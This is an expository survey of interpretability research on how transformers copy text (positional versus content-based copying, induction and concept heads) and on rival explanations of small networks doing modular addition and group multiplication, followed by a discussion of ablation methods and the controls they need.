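Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, distinguish two methods of copying. In position-based copying, the model computes the position of the next symbol and copies the symbol at that position in the source. In content-based copying (the paper's term is "context-based"), the model finds where the last few symbols of the copy appear in the source and copies the symbol that follows them. An induction head does content-based copying.

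Suppose the source is 01100111 and the model has already copied seven symbols. The last three, 011, occur twice in the source, followed once by 0 and once by 1, so matching them doesn't determine the next symbol. A circuit that tracks position can still copy the eighth symbol, which is 1.

Position-based copying is hard for a transformer. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the symbol to copy is n + 2 places back when the source has n symbols, so the distance depends on the length of the source. They prove that no one-layer transformer with a shift-invariant position encoding (one that represents only relative distances, such as rotary attention) can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. A second theorem shows that two layers with rotary attention are enough, because the transformer can then construct intermediate position signals and line up the copy with the source. The one-layer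 shortcut in the trigger task does not contradict the first theorem, because that model had a separate label for every absolute position.

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues asked five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to copy binary strings and lists of numbers. They turned extended reasoning off or set it low for three of the five. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer. This drop alone is weak evidence about how the models copy, because a copy counted as correct only if every symbol was right. A model with an independent 0.1% chance of error on each symbol would copy only about 37% of 1,000-symbol strings perfectly.

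A second experiment fixed the string length at 1,000. Each string was made by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then flipping some symbols at random. In all three models tested this way, accuracy fell as more of the blocks stayed intact. This is expected if the models copy by matching content, since more repetition means more false matches. Repetition should make little difference to a model that tracks position.

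Wen and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on strings of up to 100 symbols. Models trained on random strings in which both symbols were equally likely copied such strings perfectly, but did poorly when one symbol was much more common, which creates more repeated runs. Training on these unbalanced strings fixed that problem, but the models still failed on strings longer than those in training. The researchers conclude that the models mix the two methods, with a positional part tied to the training lengths and a content-based part that repetition disrupts.

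The behaviour supports this, but their evidence from inside the network is weaker. In one small model, some first-layer attention went to the markers around the source, which could help the model work out its position. Other attention ran along diagonals, which they read as a sign of induction. But a fixed-offset head also produces a diagonal. They would have needed to intervene on these heads to show which method each one served.

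Their proposed remedy is a position encoding called 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break. If the source and the copy are on separate lines, the symbol to copy is always in the row above at a fixed column offset, so a model can copy by position with a simple lookup. Wen and colleagues trained two language models with 1.4 billion parameters that differed only in position encoding, then fine-tuned both to copy unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The nested strings in the table are made by repeatedly doubling a string around a random symbol, so they are highly repetitive.

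| Position encoding | Unbalanced strings, length 1K | Nested strings, length 1K | Nested strings, length 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rotary | 99.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| 2D-RoPE | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.3% |

The two models have nearly the same accuracy on the kind of string used in fine-tuning, so anyone who looked only at the first column would conclude that they had learned the same thing.

### Copying words whole

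Ordinary text allows another kind of copying. A person can copy "windowpane" letter by letter, or recognise the word and write it out. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models have two routes like these. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads carry the meaning of a whole word.

To find them, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching on four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They prepared a prompt containing a repeated passage and a second prompt in which they had replaced the earlier copy with other tokens. Then they moved one head's output from the intact prompt into the altered one, and measured two things:

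- The token copying score is the rise in the probability of the next token, when that token is random.
- The concept copying score is the rise in the probability of the token *after* the next one, when the two belong to a multi-token name.

The concept score is based on the idea that a head is probably carrying a whole word if it raises the probability of the word's second token before the model has produced the first. The effects are tiny, and the top head in Llama-2-7B scores 0.0011, roughly ten times as much as the runner-up. In a check with random tokens in place of names, the largest effects were at least three times smaller.

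The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. Suppose "windowpane" splits into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, token heads attend to "window", the next token, while concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, where the model has processed the whole word. The prefix-matching score, which increases with attention to the next token, would therefore tend to be low for concept heads.

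The best evidence comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms, and replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads with their averages. In Llama-2-7B the results were:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Largely intact |
| Copy English words | Largely intact | Largely intact |
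| Translate, give synonyms or antonyms | Largely intact | Falls |

Each ablation acts as a control for the other. If removing heads only damaged the model in general, both columns would show the same losses. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but ablating token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B. The split is not absolute in the other models either, since a few heads seem to serve both functions.

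The middle row shows the problem with copying accuracy. The model can copy English words by either route, so a high score on them doesn't show which one it used. Longer passages sometimes do, though a grader checking only for the gist might miss the difference. After Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token heads in Llama-2-7B, it paraphrased a sentence they had prompted it to copy, dropping "not without pleasure" and changing "comments to" into "comments on". Llama-3-8B, after the same ablation, rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list comprehension.

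In a further experiment, the outputs of the concept heads were moved from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian into one translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". So these heads carry something like a word's meaning, separate from its spelling in any one language.

### Recalling the answer and finding it in the prompt

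A model can also copy an answer from the prompt because it already knows the answer. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found this in two-layer attention-only transformers that they trained to label handwritten characters. Each prompt shows two characters with their labels and then a third character, the query, which always belongs to the same class as one of the first two. The labels stay the same throughout training, so the model has two ways to answer:

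- It can find the matching character in the prompt and copy the label next to it. This is in-context learning, and an induction circuit can do it.
- It can remember from training which label goes with the query, look for that label in the prompt and copy it. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

Both give the right answer on every training prompt. To separate them, Singh and colleagues built prompts that break the usual arrangement:

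| Test prompt | Copying from the matching character | Recall gated by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the labels with new ones | Correct | Chance |
| Include the query's usual label but no matching character | Chance | Correct |
| Swap the labels of the two characters | Gives the swapped label | Gives the label from training |

When prompts contained neither a matching character nor the correct label, the model performed barely above chance. It therefore needed to find the remembered label in the prompt and wasn't simply recalling answers.

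Early in training, the models mostly copied from the matching character. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, they used both methods but relied increasingly on recall. By the end, the model scored 98.7% on prompts that contained only the usual label, and it gave the training label whenever the prompt swapped the two. A model that has passed 90% accuracy may still change its method if training continues, which also limits what we can conclude from the trigger experiments.

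The change inside the network was in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. The second-layer heads, which had been acting as induction heads, hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into any earlier version of the model from after those heads had formed, its behaviour stayed nearly the same.

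Even a test for composition between the layers could mislead. At the end of training, cutting the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to chance. Here K-composition, which is supposed to be a hallmark of the induction circuit, was used for recall. A researcher would have to check what the first layer writes into the keys as well as whether the second layer depends on it.

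The training data affected which method lasted. In-context copying persisted when the matching character in the prompt was exactly the same image as the query, instead of another drawing of the same character. The same change also made copying persist in a 12-layer model.

A model can also score well by memorising patterns. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences in which a random segment appeared twice among filler tokens. The distance between the copies varied at random, so position gave little help. When the repeated segments came from a pool of fewer than about 740, the models failed to learn a general copying rule within 20,000 training steps. They could still do well on familiar segments by memorising them, so removing both shortcuts required varied segments as well as varied distances.

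To detect memorisation, Song and colleagues tested copying on a longer segment and on tokens drawn from a different distribution. Two-layer models that trained on fresh segments at every step passed, while a one-layer model learned little beyond which tokens were common.

### Better copying with fewer induction heads

If induction heads did all the copying, a model with fewer of them should copy worse. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, describe a case where this prediction fails. They add a small component at the end of a transformer that points directly at earlier positions in the text. It compares the model's final vector at the current position with its final vectors at earlier ones, and turns the results into probabilities for the tokens found there. The model's prediction is a mixture:

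p(token) = (1 − λ) × p(token, ordinary output) + λ × p(token, copied)

The model learns for itself how large λ should be at each step.

Godey and Artzi tested models with 1.7 billion parameters on a block of random tokens repeated once. They counted the attention heads with an induction score above 0.3. At a total length of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads and the copy-paste models had 4, yet the copy-paste models predicted the repeated half better. The difference grew with length. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention did worse than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, while the copy-paste versions with full or hybrid attention were still almost perfect.

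Nobody trained these models to suppress induction heads. Most likely, as Godey and Artzi suggest, the new component took over much of the copying. It does roughly what an induction head does, but it isn't one of the attention heads that the score covers. Ranking the models by counting induction heads would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

Part of the induction circuit may also remain. To point at the right token, the new component needs information about what came before each earlier position, and the rest of the network has to supply it. Previous-token heads could well do this. The four remaining induction heads might also contribute, or they might do something else, and we can't tell which by counting them. Ablating them while leaving the copy-paste component in place would be a good test.

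### Controls on the input

These cases suggest several ways to change a prompt so that different methods give different answers. The most useful changes are those that should make a method give a particular wrong answer, which is harder to explain away than a general loss of accuracy.

| Control | Example | Method it exposes | Expected answer from that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the gap | Move the first trigger but keep the total length | Positional shortcut | The token at (T + 1)/2 |
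| Break the match | Replace the first trigger with filler | Positional shortcut | The token after the replaced trigger |
| Repeat part of the source | Use two runs that match but continue differently | Content-based copying | Sometimes the token after the wrong run |
| Change the label mapping | Swap two labels in the prompt | Recall gated by the prompt | The label from training |
| Test unseen lengths | Copy a string longer than any in training | Position rule tied to training lengths | No particular wrong answer |

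Breaking the match works as described only when the gaps are equal, because otherwise the shortcut points to a different position. Testing unseen lengths is the least specific control. Whatever method a model uses, it may fail on a long input because its position encoding has never been used at that length, and exact-match scoring adds to the problem by counting a sequence with one wrong token as a complete failure. Reporting accuracy at each position helps, since it shows whether errors begin suddenly at the training length or build up gradually.

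A model that passes a control has a method that works on the altered prompt, but it may use a different method on ordinary prompts. For example, Song and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores from each of eight pretrained language models, then tested the models on identifying the right name in a sentence and on sorting objects into categories. With ordinary names and labels, accuracy barely fell. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names and labels, removing these heads lowered accuracy far more than removing 50 random heads did.

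Song and colleagues suggest that the models rely on memorised facts for the ordinary prompts. This is plausible for categories, since a model may have memorised that tennis is a sport, but less so for names, where the answer depends on the sentence. Whatever the explanation, the unusual prompts made the models rely on heads that they mostly did not need for the ordinary ones, so an input control can cause the reliance it seems to detect.

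Pointer arithmetic also passes every control aimed at the positional shortcut and at recall. It might fail at sequence lengths not seen in training, because it has to move a position forward by one. But a previous-token head also has to find the neighbouring position, so it might fail at the same lengths. If it does, only a change inside the network can distinguish the two circuits.

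## Rival algorithms behind the same arithmetic results

A language model does many tasks at once, which makes it hard to establish how it copies. Researchers have therefore also studied small networks that do a single arithmetic task. They can test such a network on every possible input and write out its proposed algorithm in full. They have still disagreed about which algorithms these networks use, because different algorithms give the same answers and produce many of the same patterns in the weights.

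The usual task is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They worked out its algorithm largely by Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The network's embeddings, the vectors it learned for the numbers, consisted almost entirely of waves at six of the 56 possible frequencies, and its later parts used five of these.

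They concluded that the network places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. For frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Represent a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b in the same way.
2. Multiply the coordinates to get the point for the sum:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
3. Give each candidate answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies. This is largest for the correct c.

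On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1). Step 2 gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. In step 3 the answer 1 gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7 gets −1. With p = 113, the neighbours would get 0.998 at the lowest frequency, so the network needs several frequencies to make the right answer stand out.

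A sum of five cosines of this form explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it. But the ablation shows only that the network needs those frequencies. Ablating them would have the same effect on any algorithm that puts numbers on those circles, however the algorithm then combined them.

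### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found another way to combine the two embeddings. They trained two transformers with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives every position the same weight whatever the input, so the attention layer can add the two embeddings but can't multiply them. Both networks reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers on circles.

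The second network seems to work with the midpoint between the two numbers, inside the circle:

1. Represent a and b as points on a circle, as before.
2. Average them. The midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
3. Take absolute values of combinations of its coordinates to get the angle of the answer. This works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. Give each c a logit of about |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

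The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. These lines cut the circle into slices, hence the name "pizza". For 10 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is at 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. For 6 + 7, the midpoint is on the other side of the centre, at 195°, which doubles to 390°, also 1 o'clock. Absolute values are easy for these networks to compute because their neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

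This algorithm can't distinguish the sums of pairs whose numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the centre as their midpoint even though their sums differ. With a prime modulus p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite are still hard to tell apart. Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

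Zhong and colleagues tested for this blind spot by reducing the embeddings to a single circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's logits, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula explained 75%, which might look like a good fit without the comparison. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, later made artificial logits from each formula and found that each formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's logits. This figure follows from the extra |cos| factor in the pizza formula. The average of |cos| is 2/π and the average of its square is 1/2, so the shared fraction is (2/π)² ÷ (1/2) = 8/π², or about 0.81.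 The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported is above this, so it favours the clock over a pure pizza, but we can't tell how high the fit had to be without testing the rival formula.

### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

Zhong and colleagues defined two scores to classify many networks automatically. Q(a, b, c) is the logit of answer c on inputs a and b, and E(a) is the embedding of a.

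gradient symmetricity = average over (a, b, c) of the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E(a) and ∂Q/∂E(b)

The gradients describe how nudging each embedding would change the logit. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so it responds identically to a nudge in either and should score close to 1. In the clock algorithm, the effect of nudging one embedding depends on the other because the algorithm multiplies them.

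distance irrelevance = (average over d of the standard deviation of the correct logits for pairs with a − b = d) ÷ (standard deviation of all the correct logits)

The score is low for a pizza network because the correct logit depends mostly on a − b and so varies little among pairs with the same difference. The score is high for a clock network, where the difference shouldn't matter.

| | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
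|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Circular embeddings | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The two scores separate these networks clearly, but they are also proxy metrics. Zhong and colleagues prove that a cosine factor in a − b appears whenever a network adds the two circular embeddings symmetrically. A low distance irrelevance therefore suggests that a network adds first, but doesn't show what it does next. The trained networks combined absolute values in a more complicated way than step 3 describes.

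Many networks fit neither description. When the researchers gradually mixed ordinary attention into constant attention, the scores moved continuously from one type to the other, which suggests that some networks are hybrids. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In the rest, the number embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out those networks' algorithms.

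### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set of things that one can combine and undo according to certain rules. Another group, S₅, contains the 120 ways of reordering five items, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks handle any finite group by means of matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Such an assignment is called a representation. The proposed algorithm is:

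1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, compute the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab.

For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

In the researchers' main network for S₅, the traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the same two representations accounted for nearly all of the embeddings. They also found ρ(ab) in the hidden layer. When they ablated the part of it belonging to the larger representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

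Finding ρ(ab) in the hidden layer doesn't show that the network multiplied any matrices to get it. The last step from the hidden layer to the logits is linear, so if the logits follow these traces, ρ(ab) has to be in the hidden layer in some form, however the network computed it.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each neuron's input from either element took only a few values. Those values sorted the elements into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "all reorderings that move item 1 to position 3".

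Two neurons can test whether two reorderings of five items together move item 1 to position 5. The first reordering moves item 1 to some intermediate position, and the second fills position 5 from some intermediate position. Item 1 ends up in position 5 exactly when these intermediate positions match. One neuron gives the five possible positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first reordering and the opposite values for the second, so the total is zero only for a match. ReLU turns negative totals into zero as well, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to tell them apart from a match. Testing all 25 combinations of item and position this way identifies the combined reordering.

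The coset account also explains most of the evidence for matrices:

| Finding | If the network multiplies matrices | If the network checks cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Logits follow the traces | It computes the traces | It counts shared cosets, and the count correlates with the traces |
| A few representations make up the embeddings | It stores the matrices | Values that are constant on cosets produce the same pattern |
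| Ablating those components ruins performance | Expected | Expected |
| Neuron inputs take a few distinct values | Not predicted | Expected |
| Swapping ReLU for absolute value lowers the loss | Not predicted | Expected |

The last row comes from an intervention on 128 trained networks. Stander and colleagues reasoned that a neuron only needs to distinguish zero from non-zero, so an absolute value should work better than ReLU. It did, even though the networks had never trained with it. As they also predicted, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it intact.

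This is much better evidence than a correlation, but it didn't settle the matter. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices in a representation can permute a small set of vectors. In the main example for S₅ there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and reordering the five items reorders the vectors in the same way. Each neuron in the trained network corresponds to a pair of these vectors. For inputs x and y and candidate answer z, the pairs together give the logit

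−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU(uᵀ(b − b′))

where the sum is over all pairs b, b′ from the set and u is a fixed vector. For the correct z the matrix is the identity, and the product bᵀb′ is then largest when b and b′ are the same vector. But the ReLU term is zero for exactly those pairs, so the largest penalties drop out and the correct answer tends to have the highest logit.

Both earlier groups had found part of this. The representations describe how the vectors move, and the cosets appear because all the reorderings that send a vector to the same place form a coset. The new formula also passes the sign test, because reversing both signs amounts to swapping b and b′ in the ReLU term, which rearranges the logits of the wrong answers and leaves the right answer's logit unchanged. So the sign test, which counted against matrix multiplication, could not distinguish the coset account from its successor.

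### Checking an explanation by proof

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by trying to use each one to prove a network's accuracy. You can find a small network's accuracy without understanding it, by running it on every input, but an explanation that captures the structure of the weights should allow a shorter calculation.

They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy. It works roughly as follows:

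1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. Calculate by how much the correct answer beats the others in the idealised network.
3. Bound how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct if that difference is too small to change the winner.

The bound must be valid even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, so the error in step 3 is large and the program can guarantee little or nothing. This is useful because a researcher can't improve the result by choosing a metric that favours the explanation.

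For S₅, Wu and colleagues used the new explanation to prove that 45% of the trained networks were at least 95% accurate, and the calculation ran three times faster than trying every input. With the two earlier explanations alone, they could not obtain any useful bound on accuracy with less computation than trying every input.

This is good evidence that the new account is more complete, though it doesn't refute the earlier ones. The failure to find a bound may be due to the explanation or to the way somebody turned it into a program, and a more ingenious verifier might get further with cosets. The same applies to the 55% of networks without a strong guarantee. They may work differently, or the bound in step 3 may be too loose. A tight bound doesn't show that an explanation is unique either, because two descriptions of the same weights could both support one. (Researchers have since shown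 directly, by enumerating every circuit in very small networks, that several can pass the same causal tests.)

Wu and colleagues took the method from Gross and colleagues, who had applied it to a model that finds the largest of four numbers. Yip and colleagues applied it to modular addition and found that the model's ReLU neurons behave like a numerical procedure for computing an integral.

### Are the clock and the pizza one algorithm?

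McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

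A prime p such as 59 has no useful cosets of this kind. But a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds to a set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, which the researchers call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the overlap between them identifies the correct one. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and they observed roughly this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs.

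This template covers the clock, the pizza and the cosets of Stander and colleagues, so evidence for it doesn't favour any of them. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different clock or pizza circuits can implement it. If a mechanism is a series of testable steps, then multiplying two embeddings and averaging them are still different mechanisms. *The Clock and the Pizza* and the unified account don't really conflict on this point. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites both.

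A follow-up by an overlapping team makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock is possible in theory but does not form naturally in training. They start from the earlier finding that a typical first-layer neuron receives an input close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants for that neuron. If φ = ψ for all the neurons at one frequency, the layer depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, and its possible inputs form a disc, as in the pizza. If the two constants vary independently, the layer keeps the positions of a and b separate, and its inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock would already have computed cos(w(a + b)) by this stage, and that term appears in neither case.

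The proof rules out the clock only because it assumes neurons of this form, so the argument depends on the measurements, which are fairly strong. The researchers downloaded the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues and, in each, examined a group of neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs and formed the same kind of disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons tended to respond most strongly when a and b were close, whether attention was constant or ordinary.

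However, some evidence suggests that the two kinds of transformer differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two older scores and found that neither always separates the two kinds, which they take as a sign that the two are very similar. But in their own comparison, the distance between the two kinds is 0.77 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference, and only 0.21 for distance irrelevance. They also found that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks contain a term in a + b, and they describe attention there as a weak non-linearity. The single-circle test result is also hard to reconcile with their view, since the supposed clock network had no blind spot at particular values of a − b.

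The most plausible reading is that the clock and the pizza are distinct algorithms, but that networks with ordinary attention don't implement the clock as purely as people thought. They seem to do a good deal of averaging and some multiplication. It would help to run the single-circle test on many more of these networks and to ablate the a + b term in their neurons.

High distance irrelevance is not a reliable sign of a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. These networks form a torus, yet they have the high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetricity expected of a clock.

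This matters for Sager and colleagues, whose networks also receive their two inputs side by side. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network of their main comparison. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula explained at most another 0.12% of the variance in the logits, compared with 19% for artificial pizza logits used as a positive control. These results are convincing evidence against the pizza but much weaker evidence for the clock, because a torus could pass the same checks and the clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the networks they trained in the standard way.

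## Ablation and the controls it needs

Researchers can run a small arithmetic network on every possible input, but a language model has far too many inputs for that, so they usually start with ablation when they want evidence beyond a score. A prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, whereas ablation tests whether the model's output depends on the head. A head's attention doesn't always predict its effect on the output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer concentrate their attention about equally, but ablating one has a large effect and ablating the other has almost none.

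Ablation doesn't show what a head computes, though, and the size of the effect can depend heavily on how somebody ran the experiment.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

An ablation has to replace the head's output with something. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over some set of texts, and resampling ablation uses the head's output on a different text.

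Suppose that one number in a head's output is 6 when the model reads a true statement and 4 when it reads a matching false one, and that later layers use the difference to judge the statement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale:

dose = (value put in − midpoint) ÷ (head's own value − midpoint)

For the true statement, the midpoint is 5 and the head's own value is 6.

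| Ablation | Value put in | Dose | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 | Intact |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | Removed |
| Resampling from the false statement | 4 | −1 | Reversed |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | Pushed far past the reversed value |

In this example, zero ablation moves the number from 6 to 0, three times as far as an actual false statement would, instead of removing the signal. Mean ablation is more neutral on average, but the size of the change still varies from one pair of statements to the next, and the experimenter doesn't choose it.

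Zero ablation can also produce internal states that the model never met in training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest avoiding it for this reason. Mean ablation can remove too little, because an average keeps whatever the averaged texts have in common. For example, a function vector is the average output of certain heads over prompts for one task, so replacing such a head's output with its mean over that task would leave most of its contribution in place. Resampling uses only outputs that the head produces on real text, but a replacement may bring in misleading information from the other text, so one needs to average the results over many replacements.

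### Removing one head and nothing else

GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, and each head produces 64 numbers per position. The model joins the heads' outputs end to end, and a matrix called the output projection mixes all 768 numbers into the vector added to the residual stream. An ablation meant to remove one head has to set its 64 numbers to zero before this projection, because zeroing 64 numbers afterward removes part of what all 12 heads wrote.

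*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports finding the second version in existing code. The mistake is easy to make because the obvious place to attach a hook (code that changes activations while the model runs) is the output of the whole attention layer.

Huang ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small both ways on a copying task. The effects from the two versions correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two unrelated rankings would also share no heads in their top fives about 84% of the time, so the faulty version seems to carry hardly any information about the heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

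The control here is a software test. Huang's code checks on a small model that the ablation zeroes exactly the intended numbers, that it leaves the other inputs to the projection alone, and that removing the hook restores the original output. Readers usually can't check any of this from the paper alone, which is a good reason to publish the code.

### When accuracy can't show the damage

Each prompt in Huang's copying task contains four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again. The model has to produce the fourth word, and GPT-2 Small does so 99.5% of the time. It scores 0% on a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20.

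Ablation cannot lower an accuracy of 0%, and it lowers an accuracy of 99.5% only if it changes the model's first choice. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer in nats (natural-logarithm units). The average on the copying task was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 44%.

When Huang ablated the five most important heads one at a time, the log probability of the correct answer fell by 0.412 nats on average. That would lower a probability of 44% to about 29%. A word with a 29% probability can easily still be the model's first choice, so accuracy might not change even though the correct answer lost a third of its probability.

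### Which heads to compare with

An effect of 0.412 nats means little until we know what happens when other heads are missing. Huang chose the five heads using half of the 200 copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half, so that a head couldn't look important merely by being lucky on the prompts used to select it. Huang then compared the five with two kinds of control, drawing 1,000 sets of each:

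- Random heads, drawn from the whole model, had an average effect of 0.029 nats.
- Layer-matched heads, drawn from the same layers in the same numbers, had an average effect of 0.051 nats.

No set of either kind reached 0.412. Layer matching matters because three of the five heads are in the first layer, where damage can spread to every later layer.

These results are less impressive than they look, because Huang picked the five heads whose ablation did the most damage. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. When the ranking is that stable, ablating the top heads will do more damage than ablating random sets, whatever the heads do. The comparison shows that the heads' effects aren't a fluke, but it would have shown more if Huang had chosen the heads by a separate measure, such as the prefix-matching score.

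Neither control accounts for the size of the disturbance. Zeroing a head with a large output changes the residual stream more than zeroing one with a small output, even if the model uses neither for copying. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, controls for this by making a change of the same size at the same place, unrelated to what the component computed. The same control would work for attention heads.

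Layer matching also becomes impossible when the group under test is very large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablates a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. The group includes more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers don't contain enough other heads to form a control. The control used in the paper shared 222 heads with the group, and ablating it alone destroyed 90.5% of the copying ability, so the comparison could hardly show that the group was special.

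A further control tests whether the damage is specific to the task. Huang subtracted the five heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying and got 0.139 nats, so ablating them also reduced performance on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats. The same difference averaged 0.011 nats for random sets of heads but varied a lot, and the p-value was 0.078. Huang then ran a larger version with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result whatever it was. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274, so there is no good evidence that these five heads are specific to copying. The heads Huang selected in DistilGPT2 did pass this test.

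Arithmetic is a poor comparison in any case, because GPT-2 Small can't do it. The model gives the right sum a probability of about 0.06%, and it is unclear how a loss of 0.27 nats from there compares with a loss on a task it does almost perfectly. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) ran into a related problem in *Reading Without a Reader*, where the result of comparing ablation damage to two abilities depended on how the damage was scaled. A better control would be another task that the model does about as well as copying.

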